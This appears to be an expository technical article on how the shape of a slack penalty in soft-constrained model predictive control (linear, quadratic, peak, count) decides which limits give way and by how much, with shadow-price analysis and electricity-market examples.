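# How the shape of a slack penalty decides the pattern of constraint violations

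## Soft constraints and the measures of a violation

A soft constraint is a limit that a plan may exceed, subject to a penalty. Engineers use soft constraints when software chooses actions by optimisation and some limits are desirable rather than absolute, such as limits on the temperature of a room or the purity of a chemical product. They add the penalty to the objective, the quantity that the software minimises, along with ordinary costs such as fuel. A hard constraint rules out every plan that breaks it, however slightly.

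Common penalties for violating a soft constraint are based on the total excess over the limit across all time steps, the sum of the squared excesses, or the largest excess alone. Some methods minimise the time spent over the limit before they consider the size of the excess. Two controllers that measure violations differently can therefore respond to the same disturbance, with the same plant and limit, in different ways. One may exceed the limit briefly by a large amount, and the other for longer by a small amount. Most of the theory comes from the control of industrial plants, but the same choice arises when a learning agent receives a penalty for unsafe steps.

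### Planning under limits

Model predictive control (MPC) controls a system by planning repeatedly. In a meeting room with a cooler and a limit of 25 °C, for example, a computer reads the temperature every few minutes. It uses a model of the room to predict how the temperature would respond to different cooler settings over the next hour, which is the planning horizon. The computer finds the cheapest sequence of settings that keeps the predicted temperature at or below 25 °C, applies only the first setting, and makes a new plan at the next reading. *Predictive Control for Linear and Hybrid Systems* (Morari, Borrelli and colleagues, 2019) compares this to driving for the fastest lap, where the driver plans a path through the coming corners and plans again when a previously hidden car appears. Replanning provides the feedback needed to correct for errors in the model.

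*A brief introduction to Model Predictive Control* (Hovd, 2004) reports that MPC had become the most popular advanced control technology in the chemical process industries. MPC is attractive partly because it includes the limits in the optimisation. The best operating point often lies close to a limit, as Morari and colleagues note, and classical controllers had to keep well away from the limit because they handled limits ad hoc. MPC can run the plant close to a limit, where a disturbance can cause a violation.

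Suppose the room is at 24 °C, the cooler can remove at most 2 degrees per time step, and an arriving crowd will add 4 degrees during the next step. Even at full power the room reaches 24 + 4 − 2 = 26 °C, so no setting satisfies the 25 °C limit. With a hard limit, the optimisation problem is infeasible, meaning it has no solution, and the computer has no valid plan to apply just when the room most needs cooling.

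Industrial controllers can also face constraints that cannot all be met. In *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*, Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001) list disturbances, operator interventions, modelling errors and plant failures as causes. Hovd adds the start-up of a controller, when the plant may already be outside some of its limits. Finding a solution at one reading also doesn't guarantee one at the next. According to *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024), this is a particular concern in linear MPC because a linear model almost never matches the plant exactly.

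Some limits must still be hard. The cooler's limit of 2 degrees per step is physical, like a valve's maximum opening of 100%, whereas the 25 °C limit is a preference. Afonso and Galvão, in *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*, make this distinction between physical and operating constraints. Their example of an operating constraint is the temperature band in which operators keep a reactor to favour the profitable reaction. Outputs, like inputs, can have hard limits. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, count critical bounds for safe operation among the hard limits, even when they apply to a temperature or a pressure.

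The simplest way to restore a solution is to drop the limits that can be relaxed for the near future and enforce them afterwards. Hovd objects that this may allow needlessly large violations, and Zeilinger and colleagues object that the designer cannot tune their size. Minimum-duration schemes refine the approach by dropping the limits for as short a time as possible. Another approach first runs a separate optimisation to find how far the limits must move for a solution to exist. Soft constraints relax the limits within the main optimisation. The MathWorks tutorial *MPC Design Parameters* generally recommends them for output limits and gives the example of a car that may break its speed constraint until it is over a hill.

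### Slack

The slack of a soft constraint is the amount, never negative, by which the plan exceeds the limit at one time step. At 26 °C the room has a slack of 1 degree, and at 23 °C it has a slack of zero. Richards, in *Fast Model Predictive Control with Soft Constraints*, writes the definition as max(0, excess). In general form, the soft-constrained problem is

> minimise f(x) + φ(s), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

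Here x is the plan and f(x) is its ordinary cost, such as the cost of electricity. Each gᵢ(x) is a predicted value minus its limit, so a hard constraint would require gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. The slack sᵢ raises the right-hand side as far as necessary, and the penalty φ(s) adds to the objective. The index i runs over time steps and, if there are several limits, over those too. If the physical constraints have a solution on their own, the whole problem has one too, because a large enough slack satisfies any soft limit.

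Without the condition sᵢ ≥ 0, slack could be negative. Under a penalty proportional to the sum of the slacks, the planner could then offset the penalty for 30 °C in the afternoon by keeping the room at 20 °C in the morning.

If the penalty applies only to the largest slack, the solver can return slacks at other steps that are larger than the actual violations without increasing the penalty. An engineer who wants the true violations therefore has to compute them from the predicted temperatures.

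### Forced and elective violations

Softening the limit gives the computer in the meeting room a plan again, but it may not be the plan the room's owner wanted. For example, say the computer plans one step ahead and minimizes the sum of electricity use and the slack penalty. Each degree of cooling uses 5 units of electricity, and each degree of slack adds a penalty of 4. Full cooling uses 10 units and leaves one degree of slack, for a total of 14. Leaving the cooler off lets the room reach 28 °C, and the three degrees of slack add up to 12, so the computer leaves it off. If the penalty is raised to 6 per degree, the totals become 16 for full cooling and 18 for none, so the computer chooses full cooling.

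One of the three degrees in the do-nothing plan is a forced violation, which no available action could have avoided. The other two are elective, meaning the cooler could have prevented them but allowing them gives a better objective value. The control literature makes this distinction in other terms. Hovd calls a penalty function exact if it permits no violations when the original, hard-constrained problem has a solution, and Richards describes the same property as a guarantee that violations will not occur "unless unavoidable". An exact penalty therefore removes elective violations wherever a plan with no violation exists. Vada and colleagues similarly distinguish relaxable hard constraints, which may be violated only when the whole set of hard constraints has no solution, from soft constraints, which may be violated at any time for a penalty.

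Whether a violation is forced also depends on when one asks. With one step's warning of the crowd, the cooler could have brought the room down to 23 °C beforehand, and then 23 + 4 − 2 = 25 °C would have met the limit exactly. Once the crowd is at the door and the room is at 24 °C, the violation can't be avoided. A longer planning horizon can therefore make some forced violations avoidable, but Afonso and Galvão caution that it increases the computation and does not remove every infeasibility.

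Even when some violation is unavoidable, its pattern usually is not fixed. The planner may be able to choose between a large violation that ends quickly and a smaller one that lasts longer.

### Four measures that disagree

Write the slacks of a plan with a single limit as s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, one per time step. Four numbers summarise them:

- The total is s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ. A cost proportional to it is a linear penalty, also called L1.
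- The sum of squares is s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ². A cost proportional to it is a quadratic penalty.
- The peak is the largest single slack. A cost proportional to it is a peak penalty, or L-infinity.
- The violation count is the number of steps with positive slack, whatever its size. If the violation is unbroken, the count is also its duration in steps.

The table applies them to four invented recovery plans for an overheated room. Slacks are in degrees, every violation begins at the first step, and steps not listed have zero slack. Bold type marks the lowest value in each column.

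| Plan | Slacks | Duration (steps) | Total | Sum of squares | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | **1** | 7 | 49 | 7 |
| B | 4, 1 | 2 | **5** | 17 | 4 |
| C | 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 6 | **14** | 3 |
| D | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | **2** |

Each plan is the best of the four by one measure. Plan A violates the limit for only one step, but it has the highest peak and by far the largest sum of squares. Plan D never exceeds the limit by more than 2 degrees, but it has the largest total and its violation lasts five times as long as A's. If the four plans have the same electricity cost, the choice of φ alone determines which one the cooler carries out. All four formulas are valid, but they measure different things in different units. The total is in degree-steps and the peak is in degrees, so converting between them requires a judgment about how much a longer violation matters compared with a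 deeper one.

Designers can combine the measures. The penalty that Zeilinger and colleagues use adds a quadratic term to a term in either the total or the peak. "Duration" is ambiguous when a violation has gaps. Slacks of (2, 0, 0, 1) give a violation count of 2, but the room is not back under its limit for good until four steps have passed. The minimal-time approach that Afonso and Galvão describe uses the latter measure, the time after which the plan can stay within the limit.

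When a problem has several soft limits, the penalty must compare different kinds of violation, such as a degree too hot and a gram too impure. Weights allow this comparison and spread the violation among the limits. Vada and colleagues instead rank the limits in strict order of priority. Under their ranking, the violations (0.10, 0.01, 10000) are better than (0.10, 0.011, 0) because the first entries tie and an improvement of 0.001 on the second limit outweighs any loss on the third. They warn that reproducing this order with weights for every starting state is difficult, if it is possible at all. They recommend strict ranking for the most important limits that can be relaxed, such as alarm and shut-down limits.

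These measures apply to either a plan or the plant's actual record, and the two can differ. The penalty acts on predicted slacks, whereas the record consists of the first steps of many successive plans, with any disturbances in between. In one example from Morari and colleagues, the predictions differed visibly from the system's later behavior when the controller planned 5 steps ahead, but matched it when the controller planned 20 steps ahead. Richards simulated a moving vehicle-like system with a small constant force missing from the controller's model, which made some violation certain. The controller kept to its speed limit when it could but still exceeded it at times while moving in the positive direction. A low planned violation is therefore evidence about the record only to the extent that the model is good and the horizon is long enough.

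### When the shape makes no difference

The disagreement in the table depends on the fact that switching from any of the four plans to another lowers the slack at some step and raises it at another. Plan A has the largest slack at the first step and none afterwards. Plan D has the smallest slack at the first step and is the only plan with any slack at the fourth.

A new plan E, with slacks (4, 2), matches plan B, with (4, 1), at the first step and is worse at the second. E has a larger total (6 against 5) and a larger sum of squares (20 against 17), but the two plans have the same peak (4) and count (2). In general, if one plan has no slack larger than another's at any step and at least one smaller, every penalty that rises with each slack is lower for that plan. A peak penalty or a count may be the same for both plans, but it can't be higher for the plan with the smaller slacks.

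This result concerns only φ. Plan E could still be optimal overall if it saved enough electricity, and its extra degree at the second step would then be an elective violation.

### Safety costs for a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error, whereas an MPC controller computes each action from an explicit model. At every step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximise the total reward over an episode, meaning one run from start to finish, such as one drive across town. A second number, the safety cost, can record how unsafe each step was. For a car it might be the speed in excess of the limit, in which case it is the same as the slack. The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only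 on the present state and action. The agent must maximise the expected sum of rewards while keeping the expected sum of safety costs at or below a number d, the cost budget. Because the budget limits only the expected total, it does not cap the safety cost of any single step or episode.

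## How the price of slack selects the constraints that give way

The four recovery plans for the overheated room were given in advance, but an optimiser has to build its own. Whether it adds slack to each limit depends on how much a little more slack would reduce the rest of the objective, compared with how much it would add to the penalty.

The saving is the limit's shadow price, λᵢ, which is how much the best objective value would improve, per unit, if limit i were slightly looser. In the meeting room, where each degree of cooling uses 5 units of electricity, a penalty of 6 per degree led to full cooling and one degree of slack. Raising the limit from 25 to 26 °C would remove that slack and save 6, so the shadow price is 6. With a penalty of 4, the cooler stayed off and the room was three degrees over the limit. Raising the limit by one degree would then save 4. In both cases the shadow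 price equals the penalty per degree.

Now suppose the crowd adds only 2 degrees and the penalty is 6. One degree of cooling holds the room at exactly 25 °C. Raising the limit by one degree would save the 5 units of electricity, so the shadow price is 5. This is less than the penalty, so the plan has no slack.

### The shadow-price rule

The general result follows from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints. To state them for the soft-constrained problem, attach a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 to each limit gᵢ(x) ≤ sᵢ and a multiplier μᵢ ≥ 0 to each requirement sᵢ ≥ 0. Adding the multiplied constraints to the objective gives the Lagrangian:

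> L = f(x) + φ(s) + Σ λᵢ(gᵢ(x) − sᵢ) − Σ μᵢsᵢ

If φ is smooth, an optimal plan satisfies four conditions besides the constraints themselves:

1. ∇f(x) + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x) = 0. A small change to the plan alters its ordinary cost and moves the predicted values towards or away from their limits. With each movement valued at λᵢ, the two effects cancel, and no small change is an improvement.
2. ∂φ/∂sᵢ = λᵢ + μᵢ. The left side is the marginal penalty, the cost of a little more slack on limit i. It equals the shadow price plus the multiplier that stops the slack from going below zero.
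3. λᵢ(gᵢ(x) − sᵢ) = 0. A limit has a positive price only if the plan uses all the room that the limit and its slack allow. A room at 23 °C gains nothing from a limit above 25 °C.
4. μᵢsᵢ = 0. The multiplier μᵢ can be positive only where the slack is zero.

Because μᵢ is never negative, condition 2 implies that λᵢ is at most the marginal penalty. Where slack is positive, condition 4 makes μᵢ zero and the two are equal:

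> λᵢ ≤ ∂φ/∂sᵢ, with equality wherever sᵢ > 0.

The rule also makes sense without the multipliers. If a limit's shadow price were above the marginal penalty, adding a little slack would improve the original objective by more than it increased the penalty. If the shadow price were below the marginal penalty and the limit had some slack, removing a little would reduce the penalty by more than it worsened the original objective. The plan could not be optimal in either case. Hard constraints also have shadow prices, but no penalty caps them.

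Rockafellar explains in *Basic Issues in Lagrangian Optimization* that these conditions hold at every optimum when all the constraints are linear. Nonlinear constraints need an additional regularity condition. If the problem is also convex, which means roughly that a blend of two plans never has a higher objective value than the same blend of their objective values, any plan that meets the conditions is optimal.

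A solver can enforce the ceiling on prices instead of using slack variables. Wu, Zhou and Braatz (2024), in *A Parallel Vector-form LDLᵀ Decomposition*, prove that a linear-penalty problem with a strictly convex quadratic cost is equivalent to a search over the shadow prices alone, each between zero and its penalty weight. Their algorithm finds the prices and recovers the plan from them. With hard limits, the prices would still have to be at least zero but would have no upper bound.

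### Three limits and six units of capacity

A hypothetical plant needs 6 more units of capacity and can get them only by exceeding its limits. Each degree Celsius over the temperature limit frees 3 units, each bar over the pressure limit frees 2, and each gram over the impurity limit frees 1. Ordinary costs are the same for every plan, so the optimiser minimises the penalty subject to 3s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ ≥ 6, where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the amounts by which the plan exceeds the temperature, pressure and impurity limits.

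Let p be the penalty the plant would save per unit if it needed slightly less capacity. By Condition 1, each limit's shadow price is p times the capacity freed by relaxing that limit by one unit. The shadow prices are therefore (3p, 2p, p) for all the smooth penalties and for the peak penalty. The shape of the penalty determines p and the slacks.

A linear penalty ρ(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) has the marginal penalty ρ at every slack, so no limit's price can exceed ρ, and any limit that the plan breaks has a price of exactly ρ. The temperature price, 3p, is the largest of the three, so it equals ρ, and p = ρ/3. The prices of pressure and impurity are then 2ρ/3 and ρ/3. Both are below ρ, so these limits hold. Each unit of capacity adds ρ/3 to the penalty if it comes from temperature, ρ/2 if it comes from pressure and ρ if it comes from impurity. The penalty is therefore smallest when temperature supplies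 all 6 units, which gives slacks of (2, 0, 0).

Loosening the limits one at a time confirms the prices. Raising the temperature limit by one degree cuts the temperature slack from 2 to 1 and lowers the penalty by ρ. Raising the pressure limit by one bar frees 2 units, which cuts the temperature slack from 2 to 4/3 and lowers the penalty by 2ρ/3. Allowing one more gram of impurity cuts the temperature slack from 2 to 5/3 and lowers the penalty by ρ/3.

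With a linear penalty, the solution violates another limit only when the source with the lowest penalty per unit of capacity runs out. If the equipment physically cannot run more than one degree over the temperature limit, temperature supplies 3 units and pressure has to supply the rest, so the slacks are (1, 1.5, 0). Each further unit of capacity now adds ρ/2 to the penalty, so the 3 units from another degree of temperature would save 3ρ/2 in pressure penalty. The multiplier on the soft temperature limit stays at ρ, and the remaining ρ/2 is the shadow price of the physical limit.

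With the quadratic penalty ρ(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²), the marginal penalty is 2ρsᵢ, which starts at zero, so a very small slack adds almost no penalty. A limit that holds exactly must therefore have a multiplier of zero, and every limit with a positive multiplier λᵢ is violated by λᵢ/(2ρ). Since the multipliers are in the ratio 3:2:1, the slacks are too. Writing them as 3k, 2k and k gives 9k + 4k + k = 6, hence k = 3/7 and slacks of about (1.29, 0.86, 0.43). The multipliers are about 2.57ρ, 1.71ρ and 0.86ρ.

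These prices hold only for small changes. Raising the temperature limit by a hundredth of a degree saves about 2.6ρ per degree, but raising it by a whole degree saves only 1.93ρ, because the price falls as the slacks shrink.

The peak penalty ρ·max sᵢ is not differentiable where the largest slacks tie. *Efficient ADMM for Soft-Constrained Quadratic Programs via Generalized Slack Projections* (Schwan, Lew and Plancher, 2026) describes the usual workaround, which replaces the separate slacks with one shared slack t. Every limit becomes gᵢ(x) ≤ t, the penalty becomes ρt, and condition 2 becomes ρ = Σλᵢ + μ. The multipliers λᵢ therefore sum to at most ρ, and to exactly ρ if t is positive. By condition 3, λᵢ is zero for any limit that the plan exceeds by less than t.

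In the plant, the prices are 3p, 2p and p. They sum to ρ, so p = ρ/6 and the prices are ρ/2, ρ/3 and ρ/6. All three are positive, so every slack equals the largest slack, t. Then 3t + 2t + t = 6, and the slacks are (1, 1, 1). Once the temperature is one degree over its limit, exceeding the pressure limit by one bar and the impurity limit by one gram adds capacity without increasing the penalty. Raising the temperature limit by one degree would halve t and reduce the penalty by ρ/2, which is the price of that limit.

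A count penalty adds a fixed amount ρ for each broken limit, however large the slack. The slacks (2, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 6) all have a penalty of ρ, although the last breaks its limit by 6 grams. Minimising the count doesn't even guarantee the smallest sufficient slack, because (5, 0, 0) has the same penalty.

The marginal rule doesn't distinguish between these plans. The penalty jumps when slack first becomes positive and is flat afterwards, so the marginal penalty on a broken limit is zero. Zero marginal penalties are also consistent with (1, 1, 1), which has a total penalty of 3ρ. Small changes to (1, 1, 1) leave all three limits broken, so the optimiser can reduce the penalty only by removing a whole violation. Similarly, under the plan (2, 0, 0), raising the temperature limit by one degree doesn't reduce the penalty, but raising it by two removes it entirely.

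The problem is no longer convex, because the point halfway between (2, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) is (1, 1.5, 0), which supplies the 6 units but breaks two limits instead of one. A solver typically gives each limit a variable that is 0 if the limit holds and 1 if it may give way. Three limits have 8 combinations of these values and twenty have more than a million, although good solvers rule out many without trying them. Rockafellar calls introducing such 0–1 variables "a very serious step" because the problem may become much harder to solve or even to analyse.

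The table gives all four measures for each result. The shadow prices are in multiples of ρ and in the same order as the slacks.

| Penalty | Slacks (°C, bar, g) | Total | Sum of squares | Peak | Count | Shadow prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2, 0, 0 | **2** | 4 | 2 | **1** | 1, 0.67, 0.33 |
| Quadratic | 1.29, 0.86, 0.43 | 2.57 | **2.57** | 1.29 | 3 | 2.57, 1.71, 0.86 |
| Peak | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | **1** | 3 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
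| Count | 2, 0, 0 | **2** | 4 | 2 | **1** | no useful price |
| Count | 0, 3, 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 | **1** | no useful price |
| Count | 0, 0, 6 | 6 | 36 | 6 | **1** | no useful price |

If the plant needed 12 units instead of 6, the slacks would double under the linear, quadratic and peak penalties. The quadratic prices would also double, but the linear and peak prices would not change. A linear price at its ceiling therefore shows only that a constraint is violated, while a quadratic price also shows by how much.

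### Limits that do not compete

The linear penalty leads to a violation of only one of the plant's limits because the limits are alternative sources of the same capacity. When each limit has its own cost of compliance, a linear penalty can lead to violations of several.

Take three separate rooms that would be 3, 2 and 1 degrees over their limits without cooling. Suppose that cooling a room by d degrees costs ½d². Each further bit of cooling then costs d per degree, and d is the shadow price of that room's limit. This is another invented example, with weights chosen to make the numbers simple:

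- A linear penalty of 1.5 per degree justifies cooling each room until d reaches 1.5 or the room meets its limit. The slacks are (1.5, 0.5, 0) and the prices are (1.5, 1.5, 1).
- A quadratic penalty of half the sum of squares gives slacks of (1.5, 1, 0.5), with prices equal to the slacks.
- A peak penalty of 1.5 times the largest slack gives (1.75, 1.75, 1). The prices are (1.25, 0.25, 0), which sum to 1.5.

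Under the peak penalty, the mildest room gets no cooling because its one degree of slack is below the peak and adds nothing to the penalty. Schwan and colleagues give general formulas for problems of this form. The linear penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every excess, stopping at zero. The quadratic penalty shrinks every excess by the same fraction, and the peak penalty reduces only what lies above a common level.

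They also planned a simulated day for a building with two temperature zones, a battery and a grid connection, in 96 steps of 15 minutes. Their objective combined the cost of electricity with a different penalty for each kind of limit, and the shadow-price rule explains what each penalty did:

- For comfort they used a quadratic penalty of 0.25 times the squared slack. The marginal penalty is 0.5 at one degree outside the comfort band and close to zero at its edge. The comfort violations were spread over many time steps.
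- For grid imports above the contracted 8 kW they charged 0.9 times the day's highest excess. The shadow prices of all 96 steps together can't exceed 0.9, however many steps are over the limit. Imports stayed high for several steps.
- For the battery's charge they added a linear term to a quadratic one. The marginal penalty starts at 0.05 and rises from there, so the limit holds until its price would pass 0.05. Violations were sparse.
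- For rapid changes in cooling power they used a Huber penalty, which is quadratic for small slacks and linear for large ones. The marginal penalty rises to 0.0625 and then stays there.

The schedule agrees with the rule, but it is weak evidence about the effect of shape alone, because each penalty applied to a different quantity with its own physics and the simulation didn't apply different penalties to the same limit.

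### Price ceilings in electricity markets

Wholesale electricity markets use the linear rule too, and their shadow prices are part of what people pay for power. Grid operators choose how much each power station produces by minimising total cost, subject to limits on the flow along transmission lines. If relieving an overloaded line would cost more than a fixed amount per megawatt, their software lets the flow exceed the limit.

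In Texas, ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025) caps the shadow price at $5,251 per megawatt for overloads on the grid as it stands. For overloads that would follow the loss of one piece of equipment, the cap is $4,500 above 200 kilovolts, $3,500 from 100 to 200, and $2,800 below 100. When the shadow price reaches its cap, it stops rising and the flow can exceed the limit. Operators can then reconfigure lines, start more generators or prepare to cut off some customers.

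The cost of relief depends on how strongly the available power stations affect the line. Suppose that moving one megawatt of production from one station to another takes only 0.02 megawatts off the line. If the second station costs $56 more per megawatt-hour, each megawatt of relief costs 56/0.02 = $2,800. Under the lowest ceiling, the software will not make this shift if the price difference is more than $56.

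A much higher ceiling would prevent more overloads, but everyone whose location affects the line would face the resulting price. ERCOT calculates that using a $2,000 offer with the same 2% effect would require a ceiling of $100,000. If the overload persisted anyway, that one line could add $50,000 per megawatt-hour to the price at some locations. An engineer who sets the weight in a room's controller has no such reason to keep it low, because nobody pays the penalty.

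PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, once kept the penalty from setting its prices. Marcino and Canchi (2018), in *Transmission Constraint Control Logic and Penalty Factors*, describe a line with a target of 90 megawatts, a predicted flow of 95 and a penalty of $2,000. Because the flow exceeded the target, the first solution gave a shadow price equal to the penalty. PJM then raised the target to 95, solved again and got a price of $1,200 for the same flow. Marcino and Canchi warned that this could understate how severe the shortage was. Under PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors*, a section of its market rules in effect since June 2023, the penalty generally sets the real-time price when the software can't keep the flow within the limit at that cost or less.

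### Weights and units

A linear penalty can give each limit its own weight ρᵢ, as it does in Texas, and that weight is then the ceiling on the limit's shadow price. The invented plant violates the limit with the lowest weight per unit of capacity freed. These ratios are ρ₁/3 for temperature, ρ₂/2 for pressure and ρ₃ for impurity. If the other weights stay at ρ, raising the temperature weight from ρ to 1.4ρ leaves the violations unchanged, because 1.4ρ/3 is still less than ρ/2. At 1.6ρ the whole violation moves to pressure, and the slacks change from (2, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 0).

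Under a quadratic penalty, the slacks are proportional to 3/ρ₁, 2/ρ₂ and 1/ρ₃, so raising the temperature weight moves the violation to the other two limits gradually instead of switching it abruptly.

The comparison of ratios makes it harder to rank limits by weight. ERCOT ranks them this way in its day-ahead market, with penalties from $300,000 to $1,050,000 that generally rise with voltage, so that the software relaxes low-voltage limits first. For overloads after an equipment loss, the penalties in the top two voltage classes are $900,000 and $1,000,000, a ratio of 1.11. If the two limits compete as the plant's do, and a megawatt over the higher-voltage limit has the same effect as 1.2 megawatts over the lower-voltage one, the higher-voltage limit is cheaper to break despite its rank, because 1.2 exceeds 1.11. This difficulty led Vada and colleagues to prefer strict priorities for the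 most important limits.

Wu and colleagues soften even the physical limits of actuators, giving them the largest penalty weights to avoid impossible plans. The computed plan stays within these limits as long as each weight exceeds the shadow price its limit would have as a hard constraint. If a disturbance pushes a shadow price above its weight, the plan can include a valve opening of more than 100%.

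Changing a constraint's units has the same effect as changing its weight. Suppose an engineer converts the plant's temperature readings from Celsius to Fahrenheit and leaves every weight at ρ. A slack of 2 °C becomes 3.6 °F, so getting the 6 units by breaking the temperature limit now adds a penalty of 3.6ρ, while getting them by breaking the pressure limit still adds 3ρ. Under the linear penalty, the solution therefore exceeds the pressure limit by 3 bar instead of breaking the temperature limit, although nothing in the plant has changed.

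The quadratic and peak penalties respond less abruptly. Under the quadratic penalty, the temperature slack falls from 1.29 to 0.71 °C, while the pressure slack rises from 0.86 to 1.54 bar and the impurity slack from 0.43 to 0.77 grams. Under the peak penalty, the temperature slack falls from 1 to 0.71 °C and the other two each rise from 1 to 1.29. The count stays the same, because a slack that is positive in Celsius is also positive in Fahrenheit.

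To undo the conversion, the engineer would divide the temperature weight by 1.8 under the linear penalty and by 1.8², or 3.24, under the quadratic one. Under the peak penalty, the engineer would need to divide the temperature slack itself by 1.8 before comparing it with the other slacks.

Dividing each slack by a tolerance in the same unit is more robust, with the tolerances chosen so that exceeding any limit by its tolerance is about equally bad. A change of unit then rescales the slack and its tolerance together, so their ratio stays the same. If the tolerances are 0.5 °C, 1 bar and 3 grams, freeing the 6 units of capacity takes 4 tolerances of temperature, 3 of pressure or 2 of impurity. A linear penalty is now lowest when only the impurity limit is exceeded, by 6 grams, even though a gram of impurity frees less capacity than a degree or a bar.

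## Linear and quadratic penalties

A very small slack adds almost nothing to a quadratic penalty, whereas a linear penalty rises at its full rate from the start. This difference affects elective violations, in which a planner could keep within a limit but weighs the benefit of exceeding it slightly against the penalty on a very small slack.

### One variable and one limit

Suppose a pump runs best at 3 bar, but its operators have set a soft upper limit of 1 bar. Let x be the pressure and (x − 3)² the objective to minimize, before any penalty for exceeding the limit. A hard limit would hold the pump at 1 bar, where the objective falls at a rate of 4 per bar as pressure rises, so the limit's shadow price is 4. Since the pump can always run at 1 bar, it never has to violate the limit.

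Let the slack be s = x − 1 and the penalty weight be ρ. With a linear penalty, the objective is (s − 2)² + ρs, which is lowest at s = 2 − ρ/2 when ρ is below 4 and at s = 0 when ρ is 4 or more. With a quadratic penalty, the objective is (s − 2)² + ρs², which is lowest at s = 2/(1 + ρ), so the slack is positive for every finite weight.

| Weight ρ | Slack with linear penalty (bar) | Slack with quadratic penalty (bar) |
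|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.02 |

At a weight of 1, the quadratic penalty is stricter than the linear one because its marginal penalty, 2ρs, exceeds the linear penalty's ρ for any slack over half a bar. The two penalties give the same slack at a weight of 3. A slightly larger weight removes the violation under the linear penalty, but under the quadratic penalty, further increases only shrink it.

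With a quadratic penalty, reducing the slack to 0.01 bar requires a weight of 199. An engineer could instead lower the soft limit to 0.98 bar, and a weight of 100 would then keep the pump at exactly 1 bar. But the 0.02 bar margin is right only for this shadow price. If the best pressure rose to 4 bar, the pump would run at 1.01 bar.

### How large the linear weight must be

A linear penalty is exact if the weight on each limit exceeds the shadow price that the limit would have as a hard constraint. An exact penalty permits violations only when no plan satisfies all the limits.

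An MPC controller solves a new problem at every reading, and the shadow prices change each time. When the pump's best pressure rises from 3 to 4 bar, the shadow price of the limit rises from 4 to 6. A weight of 5, which was enough before, now leaves a slack of 0.5 bar. The designer therefore needs a weight above the highest shadow price across all states from which the controller could still satisfy the limits. This also applies to explicit MPC, where the designer computes the control law in advance for a range of states. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023) use a linear penalty in explicit MPC, on constraints that the user chooses to relax.

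### Are linear violations sparse?

Wu and colleagues argue that a linear penalty encourages sparse violations, in which most slacks are zero, and therefore encourages the controller to satisfy as many constraints as possible. They offer this as a physical interpretation of the penalty and do not prove it. Their theorems concern the equivalence that lets their solver work.

The argument is partly right. The invented plant exceeded only its temperature limit under a linear penalty and all three limits under a quadratic one. But a linear penalty minimises the total violation, not the number of violations, so it doesn't always satisfy as many constraints as possible. Among the four recovery plans for the overheated room, plan B has a lower linear penalty than plan A, although B exceeds the limit for two steps and A for only one.

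The gap between the total violation and the number of violations can be wider. For example, one valve might control the heat in four rooms. With the valve closed, one room is 4 degrees below its lower limit and the other three are at their upper limits. Opening the valve fully brings the cold room up to its limit and makes each of the others one degree too hot.

- Keeping the valve closed breaks one limit, with a total slack of 4.
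- Opening it fully breaks three limits, with a total slack of 3. A linear penalty with equal weights leads to this choice.
- Under a quadratic penalty the valve opens 84% of the way and all four limits give way, by 0.63 degrees in the cold room and 0.84 in each of the others.

The linear penalty still breaks fewer limits than the quadratic one here, but three times as many as necessary.

Mutapcic (2006) is more cautious than Wu and colleagues, and calls minimising the sum of the excesses a heuristic for breaking only a few inequalities, in a program that accompanies Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization*. The textbook's example has 100 inequalities in 50 variables that no point can satisfy together. The point with the smallest sum of excesses breaks 21 of them, while the point with the smallest maximum excess breaks 61. This doesn't establish that 21 is the fewest possible.

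### Corners and residuals

The linear penalty does well in this test partly because the whole problem is linear. A linear program that has a solution normally has one at a corner of the feasible region, where at least as many constraints hold with equality as there are variables. With 50 free variables and 100 inequalities, a corner solution puts at least 50 of the inequalities at their limits, so at most 50 can be violated, whatever the other numbers in the problem are.

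Chapter 6 of the textbook has a better-known example, about fitting rather than limits. Boyd and Vandenberghe generate a random matrix with 100 rows and 30 columns and choose 30 variables to bring 100 predictions close to 100 targets. The residual is the amount by which a prediction misses its target in either direction. They solve the problem with different penalties on the residuals and plot a histogram for each:

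- With a linear penalty on the size of each residual, many residuals are zero or very small, but there are also relatively many large ones. The histogram's vertical scale runs to 40.
- With a quadratic penalty there are many modest residuals and few large ones. The vertical scale needs to run only to 10.
- With a penalty that is zero up to 0.5 in either direction and linear beyond, many residuals are at exactly 0.5 or −0.5.
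- With a penalty that becomes infinite at 1, no residual is larger than 1. Otherwise the histogram resembles the quadratic one.

When people call linear penalties sparse, they often mean the contrast between the first two histograms. At a corner solution of the linear fit, at least 30 of the 100 residuals must be exactly zero, while the quadratic fit has no comparable guarantee.

Unlike a residual, a slack measures excess in one direction only. A residual is zero only if the prediction hits its target exactly, but the slack on a 25 °C upper limit is zero at any temperature up to 25 °C. Even a quadratic penalty can therefore leave many slacks at zero, wherever the plan would meet the limit anyway. Counting zero slacks exaggerates the effect of the penalty's shape unless the count includes only limits with a positive shadow price.

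Of the four penalties, the one with the free zone is closest to a soft constraint. It is zero for residuals inside the zone and grows linearly outside it, just as a linear penalty on temperature is zero inside a comfort band and grows by a constant amount per degree outside. Residuals pile up at the edge of the zone for the same reason that the controller holds a room at exactly 25 °C, the edge of the comfort band.

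### Quadratic performance costs

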